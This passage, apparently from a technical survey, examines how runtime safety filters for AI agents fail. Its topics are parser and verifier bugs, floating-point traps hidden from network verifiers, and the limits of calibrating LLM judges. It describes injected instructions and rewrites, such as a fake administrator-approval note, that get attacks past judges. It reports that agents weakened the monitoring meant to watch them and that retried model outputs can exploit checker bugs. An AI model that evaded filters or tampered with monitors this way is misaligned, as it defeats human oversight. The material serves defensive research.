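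LLM2Cert proves the exact statement. In one example, SMT solvers verified three of the four conditions for a barrier function. The fourth contained a cosine and had unbounded variables. dReal requires bounds, so it couldn't be used, and cvc5 ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt. LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 test problems, including 22 that SMT solvers alone couldn't fully verify.

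### Tolerances and iteration limits

The quadratic program in a barrier filter calls for a numerical solver, which typically starts from a guess and improves it until the remaining error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The command it returns can therefore miss the barrier condition by as much as $\varepsilon$:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\varepsilon.$$

This has the same form as the condition with a slack variable and gives the same bound, so $h$ can't fall below $-\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ metres per second and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the car could overrun by up to 2 millimetres.

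But the tolerance is a number without units. If a programmer writes the same condition in kilometres and leaves the tolerance at 0.001, the permitted error becomes one metre per second and the possible overrun becomes 2 metres. The designer can compensate by tightening the condition by $\varepsilon$, but only after noticing how large $\varepsilon$ is.

Solvers in fast control loops also have an iteration limit. A solver that reaches this limit may return its latest guess, with a status code showing that it didn't finish. The tolerance doesn't bound the error in that guess. Suppose the car is at $h=0$ and travelling at 20 m/s, where only full braking at 8 m/s² prevents a collision, and the network proposes to hold its speed. A solver that starts from the network's command and halves the error in each iteration would try braking at 4, 6, 7 and then 7.5 m/s². If it has to stop after three iterations,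 and the filter ignores the status code and keeps braking at 7 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

The remedy is the same as for "sat". Before sending the command to the brakes, the filter can substitute it into the barrier condition, which takes a few arithmetic operations, and switch to the fallback if the condition fails. This check catches violations caused by loose tolerances, unfinished calculations or bugs in the solver. The filter doesn't need to check that the command is the closest permitted one to the network's proposal, because a permitted command that is further away than necessary makes the ride less comfortable but no less safe.

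If the solver wrongly reports that no permitted command exists, the check can't correct the error. The filter then brakes hard when it doesn't need to, which is dangerous with a lorry close behind. A car with a single input and a single limit avoids this problem because its filter doesn't need a solver.

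## The difference between the proved design and the running filter

A proof about a filter concerns a mathematical object, such as a function that takes a proposed refund and the state of the database and returns "allow" or "block". But the shop's server runs machine code, even if the filter needs no solver. Premise P6 is that this code behaves like the function and that no action bypasses the filter.

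### What joins a proof to a machine

Several components lie between the function and the refund, and an error in any of them can break a rule that the function itself satisfies.

| Component | How it could break a cap on refunds |
|---|---|
| Parser | The filter reads an amount of 50 where the refund tool reads 500 |
| Message handling | The network delivers one approved refund twice |
| Libraries | After an error, a database library returns an empty list of earlier refunds |
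| Compiler or interpreter | The machine code makes the wrong comparison |
| Arithmetic | Rounding puts a total just under the limit |
| Hardware and operating system | Another program overwrites the filter's memory |

A parser turns the model's text into a function name and arguments. Suppose the model writes a call in which the field "amount" appears twice, first as 50 and then as 500. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the filter and the refund tool use different parsers, the filter may check a \$50 refund while the tool pays \$500. The filter can avoid this by sending the tool the values it checked instead of the model's original text.

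The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that its C code matches its specification. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists what that proof takes for granted, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. On some processors, it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. That tool relies on several provers, including Z3, so the developers trust those provers instead of the compiler for this step. They consider the list an advantage because a few specific items are easier to check than thousands of lines of code.

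### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These programs keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the servers with duplicated packets, half-finished disk writes and false errors from the operating system.

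| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The layer connecting the verified code to clients, the network and the disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One of these nine would be especially dangerous in a filter because it also let a client hide a second command inside the first. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't check whether a client's text contained any, so the server carried out both commands. If a filter and a refund tool communicated this way, the filter could approve one call and the tool could execute two.

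Another bug appeared when a Verdi server restarted. If the server couldn't open the file with its saved data for any reason, even a brief shortage of memory, it treated the file as missing and answered requests as if nothing had happened before the restart. A payments filter with this bug could restart without its record of how much each recipient had already received that day, and let through another \$500.

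One crash came from code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. A function called itself once for every log entry that another server was missing, and the program ran out of memory for these calls when that server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it, so Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the layer in which the code runs.

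IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet did discard duplicate requests, but the researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the requests were refunds, such a change could cause a customer to be paid twice. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

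The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones have far more features and users.

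### A proved monitor as a referee

MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used on recordings of agents, had no correctness proof. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues present VeriMon, a simpler monitor for the same kind of rules, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle then generated about 2,800 lines of executable code from the proved definitions.

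They used VeriMon to test two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu. A program generated random rules with two to five operators and up to six free variables. For each combination of these settings, it produced 1,000 rules and tried each on four random logs of 20 to 100 entries. Whenever two monitors disagreed, the developers looked for the cause.

Two errors were found in MonPoly. It reported a violation at a position after the end of the log, and it gave wrong results for certain rules in which the same condition appeared twice with its variables in a different order. The second error was in a heavily optimised part of the code.

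DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three ways, all involving comparisons such as "$x=24$". It couldn't read some rules at all, and one difference followed from a choice that its developers had documented. The third would matter most to a filter. The rule

$$\neg\exists x:\;x=24\,\land\,\neg P(x)$$

requires the event $P(24)$. DejaVu reported no violation in a log without that event, because it considered only values that had already appeared in the log, and 24 never had. A filter with the same fault could miss the lack of an approval for order 24 if nothing in the log had mentioned that order.

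In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues extended the proof to a faster monitor, VeriMon+, and their tests exposed five more kinds of deviation in MonPoly. Two only delayed its output. An auditor might not notice the delay, but it would leave a filter without a verdict when it had to decide. The other three were inconsistencies in sums and medians, a wrong algorithm for some minimums and maximums, and a parser that accepted empty time intervals. The algorithm for maximums mishandled values that had become too old to count, so a rule that compared a payment with the largest one made last week could have used the wrong payment.

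VeriMon isn't verified from end to end either. It uses MonPoly's parsers, with about 130 lines of unverified code to connect them, or about 170 in VeriMon+. If a parser parsed a rule incorrectly, both monitors would enforce the same wrong rule, and comparing their outputs wouldn't reveal the error.

A proved monitor can still be fast. The first VeriMon handled about 4,000 events a second on a test rule. That was slower than MonPoly's 23,000 but far more than a customer-service agent produces. VeriMon+ was faster than MonPoly on some difficult rules. In one test with 1,000 events per time step, it took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38.

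### Errors in the tools that check the proof

A bug in a verification tool can be worse than a bug in one program, because it may affect every program that the tool approves. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output. The verifier first printed a count of the errors the prover had found, then a separate message if the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading after the count. A crashed prover finds no errors, so whenever the prover crashed, the build program accepted the file, even if it contained a plainly false assertion. The copy of the prover, Z3, supplied with IronFleet crashed every time because it came with incompatible libraries.

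Fonseca and colleagues found critical bugs in verification tools, but none were in the part that reasons about proofs. They recommend that developers regularly check that the verifier rejects a false statement.

Later work has found errors in the verification tools themselves. Donaldson recounts that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, by feeding it randomly generated C programs. Others, including Donaldson's group, have tested both the verifier and the compiler of Dafny, the language that Soteria uses to verify plans. An error in such a compiler is hard to notice because the source code is correct and the proof is valid, but the compiled program behaves differently from the source. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists problems that random testing found in another verifier, VerCors.

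Hardware companies use equivalence checkers to confirm that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same thing before they approve a design. Donaldson's group tested commercial checkers with Equifuzz, a tool that generates a complicated design equivalent by construction to a trivial one, such as a circuit that always outputs 5. If the checker wrongly reports a difference, its counterexample often shows the output it computed for the complicated design, such as 7. The group then runs the checker again to see whether it will prove that the output is 7. If it does, it has produced a false proof. The group found both wrongly reported differences and false proofs in major products, and the manufacturers confirmed and fixed the errors.

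Several methods in the previous section depend on Lean, which has also had a serious bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem, a few lines long, with the marks Lean displays beside a correct proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice, partly because such a bug does harm only if it makes the tool miss an error that the program actually contains. This will seldom happen when an honest engineer writes the program.

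That argument is weaker when a language model writes the plan or the proof. Soteria and LLM2Cert both let the model try again after a failure, and repeated attempts select for whatever the checker accepts, including output that exploits a bug in it. Fonseca and colleagues also note that correct tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary. A second, independently written checker would make it much less likely that a bad plan or proof passes because of a bug.

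### When the order of addition matters

Some filters, such as the learned detectors in LlamaFirewall, are neural networks. Engineers can also train a network to calculate the safety margin $h$ for a machine that is too complicated for a formula like the braking car's. They can then use a neural-network verifier to prove that the network's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a given range.

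Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that such a proof can be right about the network on paper and wrong about the network on a computer. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. In the common double-precision format, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$. The computer has to round $2^{53}+1$, and it rounds to $2^{53}$. The same three numbers can therefore give two different sums:

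$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

A neuron in a network may add hundreds of numbers. To save time, a graphics processor adds groups of them in parallel and then combines the results. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

Let $f(x)$ be the network's exact output for the input $x$, and $R_E(x)$ the set of outputs that a particular computing environment $E$ can produce. Existing verifiers try to prove the first of these statements for a set of inputs $D$, but a filter needs the second:

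$$\forall x\in D:\ f(x)\ge0,\qquad\quad \forall x\in D,\ \forall z\in R_E(x):\ z\ge0.$$

More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't close this gap. In the example with three numbers, a perfectly precise verifier would prove that the sum is 1, while the deployed network might compute 0.

To test real verifiers, the researchers took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few neurons that compute sums of this kind. If a sum differed from its expected value, the network switched to wrong answers. When active, this trap cut the network's accuracy on test images from 98.11% to 0.11%. The researchers built traps of increasing difficulty for different orders of addition and one for different numerical precision, then tried them on ten verifier configurations.

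| Trap | Environments that set it off | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | Those with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |

With the easy trap, one combination of software and graphics processor got almost every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, but got 98% right in batches of ten. A developer who tested the network in batches of ten and deployed it on single images would have had no warning of the failure.

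The researchers designed these networks to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary network produces outputs outside its proven bounds. In most networks, rounding probably changes the output only slightly, and a small safety margin would cover the change. The attack matters more when a developer gets the network from someone else, who could hide a trap in it. The hardest trap never went off in the environments tested, but Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier should still find it, because nobody can easily list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

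They don't offer a finished remedy. If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, a standard method of calculating bounds is sound as long as it uses the same order and rounding rules. Arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places is another option, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

Hand-written filters have much less trouble with rounding. At a distance of 25 metres, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about two micrometres apart, so the car's designer can cover the error with a margin of a millimetre. A filter on payments can still go wrong at an exact limit. In double precision, $0.10+0.70$ comes to slightly less than $0.80$. If refunds totalling less than \$0.80 need no approval, the filter would therefore allow refunds of \$0.10 and \$0.70 without approval, even though they total exactly \$0.80. Counting in whole cents removes the problem.

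### The requirements on a reference monitor

Security engineers have long used the term "reference monitor" for a component that decides whether to allow each access in a computer system. They require it to run on every access, be tamper-proof and be small enough to check. A runtime safety filter needs the same properties, and agents make each harder to achieve.

An agent can often produce the same effect in several ways. The shop's agent might issue a refund with the refund tool, but it might also be able to run a command on the database, use a browser that is signed in to the payment company's website, grant store credit, or ask another agent to pay. A filter on the refund tool checks only refunds made with that tool. If the proof models the refund tool as the only way to pay, its theorem holds only for that model and not for the shop.

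A filter that tried to recognise refunds on every route would again have to judge free text and code. A better design puts the check where the routes meet, at the payment account. The shop can give the account's password to the filter alone, so that only the filter can make payments. The agent may still have a browser and a command line, but it cannot use either to pay anyone.

This doesn't work for every rule. If a customer's address must stay secret, the agent could still leak it in an email, a calendar invitation, a file name or a web search, and the only thing these routes share is the network connection. The developer then has to remove some of the routes or filter each one. The agent could also persuade an employee to issue a refund, and no filter on tool calls can check what the employee does next.

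Hardware can also bypass a check. Some devices write to a computer's memory without going through the processor, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, and its developers say the software controlling them must therefore be verified too.

To be tamper-proof, a filter has to keep its code, rules, passwords and stored totals out of the agent's reach. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. This requirement is harder to meet with coding agents because editing configuration files is part of their job. If the filter's rules are in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, the agent can change them without making a forbidden call. Running the filter on a separate machine, or under an account that the agent can't use, prevents this as long as the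 agent can't gain that account's powers.

The last requirement limits how much the filter can do. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and according to Donaldson its proofs take about 165,000 lines. Adding one feature to the kernel took roughly a person-year of new proof work. The hand-written gates for the airline tasks are small enough to review in an afternoon, but they run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a database library that nobody could review in that time. Developers can shrink the part they have to trust by moving complicated work outside it and checking the result, as they do with a solver's certificates.

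### Does verification work, or do the bugs just move?

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. Ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files, along with Lean proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked the program in April 2026. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know about the proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making more than 105 million attempts.

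The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24+n$. A malicious file can claim a size of $n=2^{64}-1$, and since the computer keeps only 64 bits of the sum,

$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive header parser, which had no proofs. The parser used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash. A filter that unpacked attachments with this code would need to block whenever it crashed, or an attacker could disable it by emailing such a file.

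One reading of this evidence is that verification works where people apply it. In support, seL4's developers cite a study of C compilers that included CompCert, which has a correctness proof. Fonseca and colleagues report that the study found more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end, and its verified optimisation passes had none.

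The lean-zip result is weaker evidence than it looks. The fuzzing mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's rules prevent most memory errors even in unproved programs. Verdi, IronFleet and Chapar provide better evidence, because the same people spent many months searching both the verified and unverified parts for bugs, using methods that could have exposed wrong results.

The other reading is that errors concentrate where verification stops. Fonseca and colleagues stress that the connecting code, specifications and scripts typically amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs rely on. Their search excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so their count can't show that those parts are safer. But it is evidence that short connecting code deserves far more attention than its length suggests. IronFleet, which had the fewest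 unverified components of the three, had no bugs in its connecting code.

Both readings can be true, but the second matters more for a filter than for most software. A compiler with one bug in its front end is still useful. An attacker who wants a forbidden refund, however, needs only one way to get it, and will target the parser instead of the verified part if the parser is easier to exploit.

How useful a proof is therefore depends on the filter. A cap on refunds takes a few lines of arithmetic that ordinary tests can cover thoroughly, so proving those lines correct would add little. A proof is much more useful for rules about the order and timing of events, because they need complicated code, and MonPoly's errors suggest that even experts get such code wrong.

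Either way, developers also have to test the parts the proof leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the connecting layer, specifications and tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. For the refund filter, similar tests could send a call with two amounts, deliver an approved refund twice, and cut the power between the payment and the update of the customer's total.

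## Guarantees that hold only with a stated probability

A filter can add up refunds exactly, but some rules, such as a shop's ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside the company, depend on what a message means. "The man at the blue house on Mill Lane is back in hospital" contains no name or number, yet his neighbours would know who he is. Filters for such rules therefore use a judge, usually a language model, that reads the proposed action and scores it. The filter blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Because the judge will sometimes be wrong, no one can prove more than an upper limit on how often it errs.

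### Misses and false blocks

The miss rate is the share of violations that the filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. If the shop lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, plus every action that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so the miss rate cannot rise and the false-block rate cannot fall.

More elaborate rules are still subject to this trade-off. For any tolerated miss rate, a theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 identifies the rule with the fewest false blocks. That rule ranks actions by how much more likely their evidence is among violations than among compliant actions, and blocks the highest-ranked ones. Ray applies the theorem to filters and concludes that no rule or combination of rules can beat this limit with the same information. A filter at the limit can reduce both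 misses and false blocks only with better information, from a better judge or more context.

Ray tested the value of context with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from text returned by a tool, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge given only the call can do no better than chance. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the rest as ties, so context helps only if the judge can use it.

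### A certificate from past violations

Conformal calibration turns a set of known violations into a threshold with a guarantee. The shop collects $n$ emails that broke the rule, has the judge score them, and chooses a tolerated miss rate $\beta$. The filter then blocks every email that scores at or above the $k$-th lowest of those scores, where

$$k=\lfloor\beta(n+1)\rfloor,$$

which is $\beta(n+1)$ rounded down.

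The proof needs the next violation to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order in which the $n+1$ violations could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from a single unchanging source satisfy this. The new violation's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, from lowest to highest. The filter misses the violation only if its score is among the $k$ lowest, so

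$$\Pr(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\beta.$$

With 99 violations and a tolerance of 1%, $k$ is 1, so the filter blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known violation. With 50 violations, $\beta(n+1)$ is 0.51, so $k$ is 0. No threshold is low enough to justify the guarantee in that case, and the filter must block every email.

The proof doesn't depend on the judge's quality. A judge that scored emails at random would get the same certificate, but it would wrongly block more emails. Ray calibrated several judges to a 10% miss rate on 60 hand-labelled tool calls. With the smallest judge, which had half a billion parameters, the filter blocked every compliant call. With a 3-billion-parameter judge it blocked 58% of them, and with a 7-billion-parameter judge it blocked 3%.

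In a larger diagnostic, Ray had 23 judges score 97 harmless instructions and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, then repeatedly calibrated on half the items and tested on the other half. Half the attacks were too few to certify a 5% miss rate, so at that tolerance the filter blocked everything with all 23 judges. At a 10% tolerance, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. Of the 92 combinations of judge and tolerance, 24 blocked everything. In 26, the data confirmed that the miss rate was within the tolerance, and in 42 the observed rate was low enough but the sample was too small to be sure. The judges also saw the instructions without context, and a request to send money may be harmless or an attack depending on who wrote it.

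An agent that makes many calls needs even more data. To keep the chance of a missed violation below 1% over an episode of 20 calls, the simplest method limits the chance for each call to a twentieth of that, or 0.05%. This requires at least 1,999 known violations. Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole episodes and so avoids dividing the 1% among calls, but it requires past and future episodes to be exchangeable.

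### What a marginal guarantee leaves out

The certificate is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the violations the shop happened to collect and the ones it will meet. It doesn't guarantee that the threshold the shop chose has a miss rate below 1%. If many shops each calibrated on 99 violations, their true miss rates would average about 1%, but about 37% of the shops would have a rate above 1% and about 5% would have a rate above 3%. A shop couldn't tell from the certificate where its own rate fell.

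A stronger guarantee limits the chance of choosing a bad filter. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, provide one for judges that answer only "block" or "allow". Such a judge has no score to set a threshold on, so they vary its instructions instead. They test each candidate prompt on attacks that played no part in writing it, then calculate an upper confidence limit on its miss rate. If a prompt misses none of $m$ attacks, the limit is

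$$1-\delta^{1/m},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. To show with 95% confidence that one prompt misses at most 1% of attacks, it has to catch 299 out of 299. With 20 candidate prompts, the number rises to 597, because a bad prompt has more chances to pass by luck. On four datasets, the prompts that Jawad and colleagues selected stayed within the chosen miss rate in held-out tests.

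A low average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of case. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a tool call has several arguments, and that an attacker who changes the account number of a payment does more harm than one who changes its note. In their tests on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, a filter was allowed an average violation rate of 10% across all arguments. The actual rate was only 2.9%, but the filter let through every recipient, account or other target that an attacker had changed. Such targets made up about 12% of all arguments in their data, so even an overall limit of 1% permits violations in about 8% of them.

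Rahman and colleagues' remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of argument. This requires enough examples of each, since $n$ examples can't certify a rate below $1/(n+1)$. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. The lowest rate they could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to pool credentials with other rare, high-risk arguments.

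### When new violations differ from old ones

A judge calibrated on one kind of task may fail on another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. It missed 15% of violations in the hand-labelled calls and 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. A shop that calibrated its filter on refund emails would have no certificate for emails about job applicants.

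Replacing the agent's model can have the same effect, because the new model may write different emails. The proof for a cap on refunds still holds after such a change, but a conformal certificate holds only if the new model's violations are exchangeable with the old model's.

An attacker can deliberately break exchangeability. Ray added a short note to attackers' instructions claiming that an administrator had already approved them. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, including Gemma-2-9B, whose miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. In a separate test with a calibrated threshold, the most effective rewrite raised one judge's miss rate from 3.7% to 89%, although the target was 10%.

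If no rewrite could raise the miss rate by more than $\eta$, the shop could calibrate to $\beta-\eta$ and keep its guarantee. But this bound must hold for every rewrite an attacker might try, and Ray lists establishing it as an open problem. Testing a few rewrites shows only that $\eta$ must be at least as large as the biggest increase they cause.

### When a block changes what comes next

No amount of data from an unfiltered agent can show how the agent will react when a filter blocks its action. Ray illustrates this with two systems that behave identically until a filter blocks their first action. One then stops safely while the other proposes a new violation, so they need different filters.

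To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions, without a filter and then with each of two.

| Filter's judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The filters used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which judges are better. The drop from 45 attacks to 30 could be due to chance. The stricter filter clearly worked, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do.

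Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them one by one. With the stricter filter, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 5 that had failed without it succeeded. With the lighter filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack. Some of these may be due to random variation, because 45 attacks succeeded against the unfiltered agent in one run of these episodes and 38 in another.

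Recalibrating on episodes recorded with the filter switched on gives a new threshold, which changes the agent's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same problem for a vehicle near a pedestrian. The vehicle keeps a distance based on how pedestrians have moved, but pedestrians move differently when that distance changes. The paper updates the vehicle's policy in stages and allows for the resulting change in behaviour at each stage. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old data to match what the new policy is expected to produce. This is still an active research problem, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the usual high-probability guarantees don't directly apply when a system keeps learning from data shaped by its own decisions.

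### ProbGuard's learned model of an agent

A filter can also estimate the chance that an agent is heading for a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. ProbGuard counts how often each state followed another in recorded runs. For example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and the stove came on next in 31 of them, so the chain gives that step a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard then uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold $\theta$.

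With enough recorded runs, the estimate $\hat p$ comes with a guarantee about its distance from the true probability $p$. In the calculations by Wang and colleagues, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\le0.1)\ge0.95.$$

An estimate of 95% could therefore mean a true chance of 85%. They calculate that the guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs for their driving tests, and that a stronger version requires 530 to 100,000 for their household tests. They used only 30 per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. They say they wanted to see whether the method was useful with little data.

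The driving tests used seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation, and a separate set of safe ones for measuring false alarms.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Shortest warning | Median warning | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 100% |

At a setting of 0.7, ProbGuard also warned about every safe scenario, so its long warning times there are weak evidence that it can predict danger. In the household tests, stopping the agent whenever $\hat p$ fell below 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. A gentler version, which only adds a warning to the model's prompt, completed 47.7% of tasks, with 14.1% unsafe outcomes. Because the model can ignore the warning, this version is a monitor.

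More runs can't correct a badly chosen set of questions. Suppose the agent often forgets the stove after receiving a second task, but none of the questions covers whether it has received one. The chain then gives the same risk with or without a second task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not from an inadequate description of the state.

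### A bound from a Bayesian posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a bound on the probability of harm that doesn't need exchangeable data. It starts with a collection of theories about how the world works, each weighted by how plausible it is before any evidence. Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the filter uses the highest of these probabilities among the theories that are still plausible.

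The mathematics determines how small a weight counts as implausible. If the true theory has prior weight $w^*$, the chance that its weight ever falls below $\delta w^*$ is at most $\delta$, because evidence produced by the true theory seldom counts heavily against it. A filter that considers every theory with a current weight $w_i$ of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha<\delta w^*$, will therefore include the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case

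$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i:\,w_i\ge\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i)$$

at every step, however long the system runs. The filter would block any action for which the right-hand side is above the tolerated risk.

This guarantee is attractive because it holds for all actions and all times at once, even if the agent reacts to being blocked. But its premises are demanding. The true theory has to be in the collection. If every theory in the shop's collection wrongly assumes that couriers record delivery dates accurately, the evidence will favour whichever wrong theory fits best, and the bound may be false. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true or what weight it started with. If that weight was one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below one in a hundred million. A single far-fetched theory with slightly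 more weight than that could then block every refund by predicting disaster. The weights also have to be exact, but computers can generally only approximate them for theories rich enough to describe the world.

### How doubts add up

Even a deterministic proof gives only a probable result if its premises might fail. Suppose a filter depends on five premises and each fails in 0.1% of episodes. Then

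$$\Pr(\text{at least one fails})\le5\times0.1\%=0.5\%,$$

whether or not the failures are related. That sounds reassuring for one episode. At a rate of 0.5%, however, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent episodes is

$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx99.3\%.$$

To keep that chance below 1%, the combined failure rate of the five premises would have to be no more than about one episode in 100,000. Not every failure would cause a violation. For example, the delivery date may be wrong by a day when the customer is well within the limit.

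The 0.1% figure is only illustrative. Nobody has measured such a rate for most of the premises, and 0.1% may be far too low for translated rules, since one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong.

Some premises also don't fail independently in each episode. The gift-card formula was wrong from the day its developers wrote it. Suppose a shop has a 0.5% chance of having deployed a formula with a similar flaw. Over 1,000 episodes, that chance stays at 0.5% instead of climbing to 99.3%, as it would with independent failures, but if the flaw exists, it affects all 1,000. The average number of exposed episodes is five either way. However, the shop can notice and repair scattered failures as they occur, while an attacker who finds a permanent flaw can use it every day.

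### Shared causes

If a guarantee needs all five premises to hold, failures that coincide do less harm than scattered ones. If one faulty server caused all five failures in the same episodes, only 0.1% of episodes would be affected instead of 0.5%. But shared causes do harm when one part backs up another, as when murky water blinds both of a vehicle's sensors.

Language models seem prone to shared mistakes. Ray tried twelve rewrites on 34 attack instructions, using two judges with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The rewrites raised the judges' miss rates by 45 and 64 percentage points. For 41% of the instructions, a single rewrite got past both judges, compared with about 29% expected if their errors were independent. The test is small and Ray selected instructions that a judge had already flagged, but it gives little support for treating a second model as an independent safeguard.

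### The case for layered contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to organise these probabilities. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents. One layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. Another uses sensor readings to check whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and cancels a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. A control layer limits the robot's movements and the force of its arm. Each layer's contract states the probability that its guarantee holds if its assumption does, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

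If $U$, $O$ and $F$ stand for the three guarantees holding, in that order, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=\Pr(U)\,\Pr(O\mid U)\,\Pr(F\mid U,O).$$

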